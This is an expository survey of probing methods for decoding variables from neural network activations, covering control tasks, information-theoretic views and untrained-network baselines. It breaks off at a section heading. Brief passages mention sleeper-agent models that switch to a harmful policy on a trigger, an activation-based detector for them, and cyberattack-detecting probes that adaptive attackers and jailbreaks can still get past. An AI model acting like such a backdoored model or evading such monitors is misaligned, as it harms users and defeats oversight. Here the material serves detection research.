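# Baselines and confounds for claims that a variable is decodable from neural activations

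## What it means to decode a variable from activations

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The researcher then trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or where on the globe a named city lies. This property is the target variable. If the probe predicts the target better than chance on inputs it was not trained on, the target is decodable, and researchers often then write that the network "represents" it. Neuroscientists make a similar argument when they predict what an animal sees from recordings of its neurons. Probing takes little compute, and researchers have used it to support claims that language models represent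 grammar, geography, the state of a board game and the truth of a statement. The strength of such a claim depends on what else could have produced the probe's score.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in a transformer, the dominant architecture for such models. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. At this point "bank" has the same row whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

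The layers then change these vectors, and they do so by addition. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its own result. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

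$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer another matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The vector $h_\ell$ is an activation, the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. (Papers also call it a "hidden state", "representation" or "residual stream".) Its length is the same at every layer: 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model from Meta and 8,192 in the largest. Since every layer only adds, an activation is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Early activations therefore still resemble that embedding. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained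 probes to name the token at each position, and they did very well in the earliest layers. Later activations mix in more of the context. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, so researchers often probe there.

The tense of a sentence can seldom be read from a single coordinate of the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space. A probe uses labelled examples to search for such a direction.

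### What a probe is

For a target with two values the usual probe is logistic regression. It takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a single constant. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.2, the formula gives a probability of 0.77 that the label is 1; if it is −1.2, the probability is 0.23. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that the training examples get high probabilities for their correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network stays frozen during fitting.

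Ridge regression is the usual way to decode a quantity such as a latitude or a year. It predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$, choosing the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training examples plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to zero. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge regressions from the activations to latitude and longitude.

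Both probes are linear. Most researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible one might compute the target itself from other information in the activation, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a small neural network with 256 hidden units as the probe. On the largest Llama-2 model, it explained 92.6% of the variance in world coordinates, compared with 91.1% for ridge regression. They took this small difference as strong evidence that the information is available in linear form.

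### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has 1,000 sentences, 500 in the past tense and 500 in the present, and a language model whose activations have 768 numbers each. She runs every sentence through the model and saves one layer's activation at the last token. This gives her a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns, plus a label column with 1 for past and 0 for present. She sets aside 200 rows at random, 100 of each tense, and uses the other 800 for training.

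She fits a logistic regression, with 768 weights and one constant, to the 800 rows. Then she fixes those 769 numbers and applies the formula to the other 200 activations, counting a probability above 0.5 as "past". The probe gets 180 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 90%. Always answering "past" would have got 100 right, or 50%, so the probe beats that baseline by 40 percentage points.

Only the score on the 200 test examples counts. With 769 adjustable parameters and 800 training examples, a linear probe without a strong penalty can reproduce almost any labelling of the training set, even one made by coin tosses, so a perfect training score would be almost no evidence that the variable is decodable. For the same reason, everything the analysis learns from the data, not only the probe's weights, has to come from the training examples. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which re-examines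 earlier decoding results, fitted even the rescaling of the activations on training data only and chose the ridge penalty without using the test examples. A random split can still leak information, for instance if sentences about the same person end up in both the training and test sets.

Luck is not a serious explanation for the 90%. Someone who guesses on 200 sentences will get about 100 right, give or take 7, and 180 lies more than eleven such steps above that. The 90% does have some play in it: with another 200 sentences of the same kind the same probe would probably score between 86% and 94%. (Both calculations assume that the sentences are independent of one another, which real datasets do not always grant.)

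*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. The definition can matter a great deal. The survey describes a small transformer, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at a layer near the middle of the model. Someone who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model did not keep track of the board in any linear way. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the probing literature that a low score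 is weak evidence of absence, because it rules out only a linear readout at the place where the researcher looked.

### How to read the scores

Probing studies mostly report accuracy, AUROC, or R-squared. Each has a different chance level, which is the score of a predictor that ignores the activations. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, and its chance level is the share of examples with the most common label. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and its chance level is 0.5. R-squared, which is used for quantities, is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. Its chance level is 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

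Chance accuracy depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. If 900 of the 1,000 invented sentences had been in the past tense, a probe that had found nothing would have scored 90%. With nine equally common labels, chance is about 11%, and 50% would be a respectable result. AUROC does not have this problem, since it depends only on how the probe ranks positives against negatives. R-squared can fall below zero, despite its name. The documentation of *r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, includes a case where the true values are 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, and the score is −3. On test data, a negative value means that the probe did worse than always predicting the average would have.

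The highest achievable score can also vary, because no probe can score perfectly when the input does not fully determine the target. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses, in which the model is given the results of several studies and has to estimate the effect behind them all. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends partly on a hidden quantity that the model must infer. When Garg switched to test data in which sampling noise dominated, the probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of this drop came from the data, not from the activations becoming less informative. Garg had written the simulation, so he could calculate the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input, and that had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47.

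### Three claims on one score

Researchers use a score like the invented 90% to support three different claims, and words such as "represents" and "encodes" do not distinguish between them. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) found that earlier authors took good probing performance as a sign of a representation's "quality", or of how "readable" or "extractable" its information is, often without defining these terms precisely.

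The weakest claim is that some linear rule recovers tense from these activations. The held-out score directly supports this claim.

A stronger claim is that the network came to carry tense in this form because it was trained to predict text. The verb "learn" usually signals this claim. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, write that language models learn linear representations of space and time. Supporting such a claim requires knowing what the activations would have been like without training, and a trained network's activations on 200 test sentences don't provide that information.

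The strongest claim is that the network uses the variable, meaning that its later layers depend on it and that removing or altering it would change the output. Belinkov points out that probing leaves a gap here, because the researcher trains the probe after the network and scores it without reference to the network's own task. In the invented example, the language model isn't used after the 1,000 activations are saved, so the probe would reach the same 90% even if the later layers did not use the direction $w$ at all. Barez and colleagues note that this could happen if an activation still contains leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Gurnee and Tegmark say that good held-out performance does not imply use, and they went on to look for individual neurons that respond to place and time and to intervene on them.

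Not every purpose needs all three. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built the detector from a single direction in the activations, and it distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. Being able to read out the variable is enough for an alarm, provided that the activations in deployment resemble those used to test the detector. Whether the model acts on that direction matters when someone wants to explain the harmful behaviour or switch it off by editing the activations.

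Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what it should be compared to. In the invented example, the probe's 90% has so far been compared only with guessing, which leaves four questions open. Would a probe do as well on activations from an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights? Would a simple classifier do as well if it saw only the words of the sentences and no activations? Could the probe have memorised which words go with which label, with the same words reappearing in the 200 test sentences? And is it detecting tense, or something that goes with tense in these 1,000 sentences, such as their length or source?

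## Four views of what a high probe score shows

Researchers disagree about how many of these questions they must answer before a probe's 90% score means anything. Some hold that a simple probe that works on new data is enough evidence. Others count only how far its score exceeds a control's. A third group argues that the information was already in the input, so only the ease of extracting it is worth measuring. A fourth holds that no score, whatever the controls, shows that the network uses the variable. Part of the dispute is over whether the 90% is supposed to support a claim of decodability, learning or use.

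### The simple-probe view

The classic case for simple probes comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image networks to predict the image's class, then compared the classifiers' errors. They suggested thinking of the probes as thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

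Alain and Bengio argue that because the last layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier, training pushes the activations that feed it into a form in which a linear rule can tell the classes apart. A linear probe applies the same kind of classifier to an earlier layer, so its error measures how far the activations there are from a form the last layer can classify. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth. It fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point. Nobody had trained the middle layers to be linearly readable, and Alain and Bengio describe this steady improvement as a by-product of training the last layer.

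Simple probes have also revealed a fault that a network's results did not show. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that let the signal bypass the first 64. The shortcut made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through those 64 layers.

A similar argument applies inside a language model. A feed-forward block begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix, and each row of that matrix is a list of weights, like the probe's $w$. If a probe can read tense from $h$ with one list of weights, then (leaving rescaling aside) a neuron in the next block could do the same. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez suggested in 2019 that simple probes may reveal whether the information has a structure that later computations can easily use. According to Belinkov, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues warned in 2018 that a complex probe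 might infer features that the network does not use, and they thought a linear probe was the safer guide to the features it does use.

On this argument, a high probe score shows that the next layer *could* read the variable. The argument is strongest in Alain and Bengio's experiments, because there the probe predicts the same classes that the last layer has to output. It is weaker for a probe that labels a language model's activations "past" or "present", because the model isn't trained to output those labels. Alain and Bengio also allow for probes on other labels, but they then ask only whether information about the chosen factor is present at that point in the model, which is the claim that the factor is decodable.

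That claim is enough for people who build monitors, and they needn't care whether the probe is simple. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, several of them small neural networks, on activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their test on new data was demanding, because four of the nine kinds of error they measured were on types of input absent from the probes' training data: harmless long inputs, attacks inside long inputs, known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and attacks written by an automated adversary. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini itself when prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The results also depended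 heavily on the choice of new data. Existing types of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the improved probes still did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

If such a probe actually responded to hackers' slang, that would invalidate a claim about how Gemini represents harmful intent. It would affect the monitor only once attackers changed their vocabulary, and a well-chosen test set might reveal the weakness before then.

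### The margin view

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a probe's score depends on what the probe itself learns as well as on what the activations contain. If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, when a probe scores highly at labeling parts of speech, either the network or the probe may have learned to identify them.

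Hewitt and Liang separate the two by taking a probe's accuracy on the real task and subtracting the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word type gets one random label. They call the difference selectivity and found that it can differ widely between probes with nearly equal accuracy. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy, and write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong, because a large margin over random word labels makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised words, but the probe could still be detecting sentence length.

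The control therefore has to fit the suspected rival explanation. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied most closely had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

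*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the demand for controls to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper argues that a finding about a network's internals is a statistical estimate, so it should come with a measure of uncertainty and beat an explicit alternative hypothesis. An untrained network is the most obvious alternative, and the paper reports that testing against one removes some false discoveries in probing. Other alternatives include a network with one block reset to random weights, a partly trained copy of the network, and the real activations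 with shuffled labels.

More data would reduce the noise that comes from having too few examples, but it would not fix every fault on the paper's list. Sometimes the measurement doesn't match the claim, as when someone measures linear decodability and reports that the network *computes* the concept. More examples would then give a more precise estimate of decodability, which is still the wrong quantity for that claim.

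The paper also argues, in response to engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness, that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce spurious results ("dead salmons") if it lacks an alternative hypothesis or an estimate of uncertainty. This is a fair point, but the dispute with monitor builders is smaller than it sounds. Kramár and colleagues compare their probes with a rival method that reads the same prompts, and they warn that some of their error bars are wide. They have no pressing reason to run an untrained copy of Gemini, since they make no claim about what training put into the activations.

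If someone does make that claim, the margin over an untrained network is directly relevant to it. The margin over a control task concerns decodability, since it indicates how much of the score is due to the activations and how much to the probe.

### The extraction view

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask what it could mean for activations to contain information about a target, and they answer with a standard quantity, mutual information. Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations that the network computes from it. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the target, which is one bit for tense if half the sentences are in the past. $H(T \mid R)$ is the number of bits still needed by someone who knows the activations. The information that the activations carry about the target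 is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The network computes $R$ from $S$ and has no other access to the target. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

No amount of processing can add information about the target to the input. Nor need a network lose any. If every sentence produces different activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because sentences can be listed one after another while the space of possible vectors is vastly larger, so an exact collision is extremely unlikely. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

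Two sentences with invented activations are enough to show the consequence:

- "She walks home." → (0.31, −1.20) → present
- "She walked home." → (0.87, 0.45) → past

If a present-tense sentence and a past-tense sentence produce different activations, the rule "present for the first set of activations, past for the second" recovers the tense without error, whether the model is trained or has random weights. A long enough list of such rules would do so for every sentence. No experiment is therefore needed to show that the layer contains the tense, unless the network has discarded part of the input or not yet gathered it. The embedding matrix is one such exception, because its rows carry no context.

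Alain and Bengio had accepted this premise four years earlier. They state the inequality and print a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump of raw computer data. They remark that the dump holds more information, but only the picture would let a person react in time. They concluded that networks distil useful representations and that information content is the wrong thing to look at, so they kept the probe linear.

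Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about the choice of probe. A probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the average number of bits needed to state the target with the help of the probe's predictions. In expectation it cannot fall below $H(T \mid R)$, and it exceeds that value by exactly as much as the probe's probabilities depart from the true ones. Hence

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

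A better probe raises the right-hand side and brings it closer to the true value. To estimate how much information is there, researchers should therefore use the best probe available, however complex, because a deliberately weak one gives a worse estimate. On this account, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice, because the two are the same.

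Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English parts of speech at 3.61 bits. This fell to 0.23 bits given the activations of multilingual BERT, a language model that covers many languages, and to 0.39 bits given fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of its sentence. Context therefore removed only another 0.16 bits. For Basque, more entropy remained with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29 bits). Under the paper's own assumptions, the true values cannot be in that order, because the word's identity is recoverable from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the finite training set, although they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Real probes measure what can be learned from a limited number of examples, which is closer to *ease of extraction* than to information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that the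 field study ease of extraction, but they leave its definition to others.

Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed one definition the same year, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe and those that correct its mistakes. In an invented example, 10,000 sentences are half past tense and half present, so sending their tenses without a probe takes 10,000 bits. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and gives every answer 90% confidence, cuts this to about 4,700. The probe reduces the total only if its own description takes fewer than the 5,300 bits it saves, or just under 7 bits for each of its 769 numbers. A list of rules like the two above saves nothing, because writing down a tense for every activation takes as many bits as sending the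 tenses directly.

Extraction in this sense still concerns decodability, but treats it as a matter of degree. It also still requires comparisons. A description length of 6,000 bits means little without knowing how many bits are needed to encode the same labels given the raw text or the activations of an untrained network.

### The use view

The remaining view concerns only whether the network uses the variable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, hold that probing cannot determine whether a network needs a property for its task. They found that probes could decode tense about as well from networks whose training task made no use of it as from networks whose task did. They argue that a successful probe indicates that the activations contain something correlated with the property, but not what it is or how many such things there are.

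Controls cannot show whether later layers read the tense direction. The probe's 90% score, its margin over any control at the same layer, and its description length depend only on activations that the later layers do not affect, so they would be the same either way. The simple-probe argument has the same limit, because it shows only that the next layer *could* read the direction.

Ravichander and colleagues still see uses for probes. They suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, although a linear probe's failure rules out only a linear readout. Probes are also informative when someone plans to pass the activations to another system and wants to know what information will be available to it. In that case, how the information got there is irrelevant.

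In his own review, Belinkov, who co-wrote that paper, says he thinks absolute claims about the "quality" of a representation are hard to sustain. With better controls and measures, researchers can make relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. To show that a network uses a property, they need to change the activations and observe what happens to the output. The early intervention studies he surveys reached different conclusions about how reliably probes identify features that the network uses. Ease of extraction may still be some evidence of use. He cites a study by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to follow properties with shorter description lengths.

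### Where the views part

Few researchers hold only one of these views. Pimentel and colleagues want controls as much as Hewitt and Liang do, but disagree with them about which ones to use. The disagreements reduce to eight questions.

1. Does a high score from an untrained network count against the trained one? On the margin view it does. The data-processing argument predicts such scores, and a monitor builder can ignore them.
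2. If a classifier that sees only the input does equally well, has the probe revealed anything about the network? The extraction view makes this the central comparison.
3. Should a probe lose credit for being able to memorise words? Hewitt and Liang think so, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why anyone should punish memorisation.
4. What is chance level when the examples are not independent, or when the researcher reports the best of many layers? Fresh test data is enough on the simple-probe view only if it really is fresh.
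5. Does a probe for a quantity, such as a city's latitude, have to work on cities it has never seen?
6. If the format or topic of a text goes with the label, does it matter that the probe may be reading the format? It matters to anyone explaining the network, and less to a monitor builder whose users will keep to the same format.
7. Can a researcher remove a confound by matching examples or by regression, without removing part of the target as well?
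8. What evidence would show that the network uses the variable, if no probe score can?

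## What the score of an untrained network tells us

Suppose the researcher with the 1,000 invented sentences makes an untrained copy of her language model, with random weights. She runs the same sentences through the copy, saves the same layer's activations and fits a new probe to the same 800 examples. The new probe could easily get three quarters of the 200 test sentences right, where guessing would get about half, even though the copy has learned nothing about English.

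*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces this kind of result to two early probing studies, Conneau et al. (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019), which recovered information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy. Several recent studies use an untrained copy of the network as a comparison, but researchers disagree on what its score means.

### Why random weights leave so much readable

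Random weights scramble the input the same way every time. An untrained embedding matrix gives "walked" an arbitrary row of numbers, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe trained on enough past-tense sentences containing "walked" can learn to associate that row with the label "past".

Something similar holds for whole sentences. If the researcher averages the embeddings of a sentence's tokens, she gets

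$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n} E^\top c,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $c$ lists how often each token in the vocabulary occurs in the sentence, and $E$ is the embedding matrix. When $E$ is random, this is a random projection, which squeezes perhaps 30,000 counts into 768 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances. If a matrix $R$ has $m$ rows, and its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, then for any two points $x$ and $y$

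$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Rx - Ry \rVert^2 = \lVert x - y \rVert^2,$$

with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$. For $m = 768$ that is about 5% of the squared distance, or under 3% of the distance itself. A set of 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs, and even the worst-preserved distance among them will typically be off by only about 12%. Sentences with different words therefore stay apart, and a rule that adds up a weight for each word still works approximately after the projection.

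The later layers do less damage than one might think. A random square matrix $W$ almost certainly has an inverse, so every linear rule $w$ that works before the multiplication has an exact counterpart after it:

$$w \cdot x = \big((W^{-1})^\top w\big) \cdot (Wx).$$

Fitting the probe's new weights may take more examples, but the matrix has not removed any information. Nonlinear steps can lose information, but in a transformer the original embedding remains a term in the residual stream's sum, however many random blocks follow.

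Attention also carries information between positions without any training. Small random weights produce attention scores close to zero, so softmax spreads the attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and the activation at the last token includes something like an average of the sentence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how well this information can be decoded at later positions. They gave three randomly initialised networks a list of nine numbered sentences and added a random vector, with eight times the norm of a typical activation, to every token of one sentence. A linear probe just after the list identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, and a probe 256 tokens later identified it 21.5% of the time. Without the added vector, the figures were 11.5% and 10.9%, close to the one-in-nine chance level.

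An untrained network's score depends on each token having a consistent embedding. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, and sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A language model described each entry, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where in a text the entry was active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the scores for randomised copies overlapped with those for the trained model. When the researchers instead used a fresh noise vector as the embedding for each occurrence of a token, the scores fell almost to chance, even though all the other weights were trained.

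Information about the input fades with depth in an untrained network. In *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models*, Ware (2024) fitted probes to untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict each word's part of speech and the frequency of short word sequences. The probes predicted both, but less well than probes on the trained model, and their scores declined from layer to layer. One would expect this decline if each random block adds material mostly unrelated to the current word.

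### Combinations that no linear rule could read from the input

A random network can even make a variable linearly decodable when it was not linearly decodable from the network's input. The standard example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary variables is 1. Take sentences about where a city is. Let $a$ be 1 if the claim without "not" is correct, and let $b$ be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The truth of the sentence is then the XOR of $a$ and $b$. "Paris is in France" ($a=1$, $b=0$) and "Paris is not in Spain" ($a=0$, $b=1$) are true, while "Paris is not in France" ($a=1$, $b=1$) and "Paris is in Spain" ($a=0$, $b=0$) are false.

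No linear score $s(a,b)$ can separate the true sentences from the false ones. It would have to be positive at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1). But $s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$ for any linear score, so the two sums cannot have opposite signs.

One neuron removes the obstacle. Take $f = \max(0,\, a + b - 0.5)$, which is 0 when both variables are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.5 when both are. Then

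$$3a + 3b - 4f$$

is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe that can read $a$, $b$ and $f$ can read the XOR. Nobody has to choose the neuron for this purpose. Almost any neuron of this kind will do, with other coefficients, provided that it is active for some of the four combinations and silent for the rest. A wide random layer is likely to contain many.

The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* and the discussion under it concern whether trained language models make XORs readable even for unrelated pairs of features. One participant put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. The probes for name and sentiment each passed 90%, while the XOR probe reached 75% at best. If the four combinations of name and sentiment are equally common, a linear probe can score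 75% by computing OR instead, which matches XOR in three of the four, so 75% is the baseline to beat. Another participant reported that probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000.

The question matters because a model could hardly set aside a direction for every XOR. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, and more than a million XORs if we include those of three or more features. Some participants thought the XORs were decodable by accident. If the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads, a probe can use that small, systematic difference to decode their XOR. Others thought that a model might compute many combinations early on in case a later layer needs them.

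Random weights help to distinguish these explanations, since usefulness cannot explain an XOR in a network that has learned nothing. The post's author repeated the experiments on a "reset" version of LLaMA-2-13B, with the numbers shuffled within each weight matrix. Another participant sent artificial inputs through ten random layers with skip connections. Some probes in the discussion scored below 50%, apparently because the dataset was small. With few statements about India, a split that puts more of the true ones in the training set leaves more false ones for the test, so the author reran the comparison with 10,000 generated texts. Even a clear result from a reset network would not fully explain the XORs in a trained model, which may have some by accident and others because they reduce its errors, as one of the main contributors to the discussion expected.

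The XOR case shows that, for probing in general, a variable's absence in linear form from the input is weak evidence that training made it linearly decodable, because the random layers may have done so.

### A test against a hundred random networks

A single untrained copy gives a single score, and another draw of random weights would give a somewhat different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher draws $B$ random networks, fits a fresh probe to each and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score, then

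$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

In the invented example, if 3 of 100 random networks scored 90% or higher, $\hat p$ would be 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more draw among 101, and its chance of ranking in the top four would be at most 4/101. The guarantee holds for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how strong the evidence can be. The lowest possible $\hat p$ is 1/101 with 100 random networks and 1/21, just under 0.05, with 20.

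The paper applied this test with $B = 100$ to three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes predicted whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative, using BERT activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. The probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from its random copies at any layer. An average over random embeddings is a projection of word counts, as above, and words like "awful" are strong evidence of a film review's sentiment.

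BERT's training may still have taught it something about sentiment. The gap between BERT and the random copies, measured in effect size, grew clearly towards the later layers, although it never became significant. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe also had only 900 training sentences, hardly more than its 769 parameters. A larger sample might show a significant difference.

The second task was predicting part of speech, using 500 sentences of news text and one logistic regression per layer for all words and tags. BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The other layers did not beat the random copies, though the paper warns against concluding that they lack part-of-speech information. Both these layers and the random networks contain it, because much of a word's part of speech follows from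 which word it is ("the" is always a determiner).

The third task repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name experiment on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. This time the 100 comparison networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks after them. Ridge regression on the embeddings alone, averaged over the tokens of each name, explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing those embeddings through random blocks lowered the figure to about 38% at the last layer. The trained model scored higher than the comparison networks, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

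A difference of twenty-five standard deviations can be a small improvement, because the unit is the spread among the random networks, which can be tiny. The paper describes the improvement as slight. Random blocks are also a weak baseline because they degrade the information in the embeddings. Trained blocks that passed this information on unchanged would stay at 45% and beat the baseline of 38%. Showing that the trained blocks improve the map therefore requires comparing the last layer with the embeddings as well as with the random blocks.

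### When most of the score survives without training

The untrained comparison gave an even starker result outside language. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. They saved its activations for 32,054 molecules and fitted linear probes for eleven properties. The probes scored highly, with an R-squared of 0.996 for molecule size and an AUROC of 1.000 for whether the molecule contained a halogen. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the classification probes fell to chance, so memorisation did not explain the scores.

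An untrained network with SynFlowNet's architecture scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and marginally better on size. For drug-likeness, which SynFlowNet's training had rewarded, R-squared was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The network receives a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and all eleven properties can be calculated from that graph, so training could add little.

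A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation, and with $B = 1$ the test above could never give a value below one half. They acknowledge this limit but do not expect other initialisations to make the 0.005 gap in drug-likeness significant, because it lies well inside the variation between their probe runs. They conclude that such probes should not serve as evidence of learned chemistry, but not that training failed. Unlike the untrained network, the trained one generates drug-like molecules that chemists could make, and these probes do not detect this difference.

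Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a language model's activations mark a passage as memorised, whatever the passage says. They trained a probe to distinguish several memorised texts, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from paraphrases that the model could not recite. They then tested the probe on a text and paraphrase that were not in the probe's training data. Because any two versions of a text differ in wording, they also measured how accurately a probe could distinguish two paraphrases, neither of them memorised, and subtracted that accuracy from the first probe's. The difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of the trained Pythia-70M.

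A randomly initialised Pythia-70M had a gap of 0.188. It cannot have memorised anything, so more than half of the trained model's average gap could have come from something other than memorisation, presumably differences in wording that the subtraction did not remove. Rupa and Andy make the milder claim that the architecture accounts for part of the effect and pretraining for the rest.

Comparing the two networks' averages across layers hides the most informative difference, which is how the gap changes with depth. In the random network, the gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer. A leftover trace of wording should fade with depth, as it did in the random network, so it does not explain a peak in the middle layers. The comparison therefore weakens the evidence from the early layers but leaves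 the evidence from the middle layers largely intact. Testing a hundred random copies would show how much this pattern varies with the random weights.

### Choosing what to randomise

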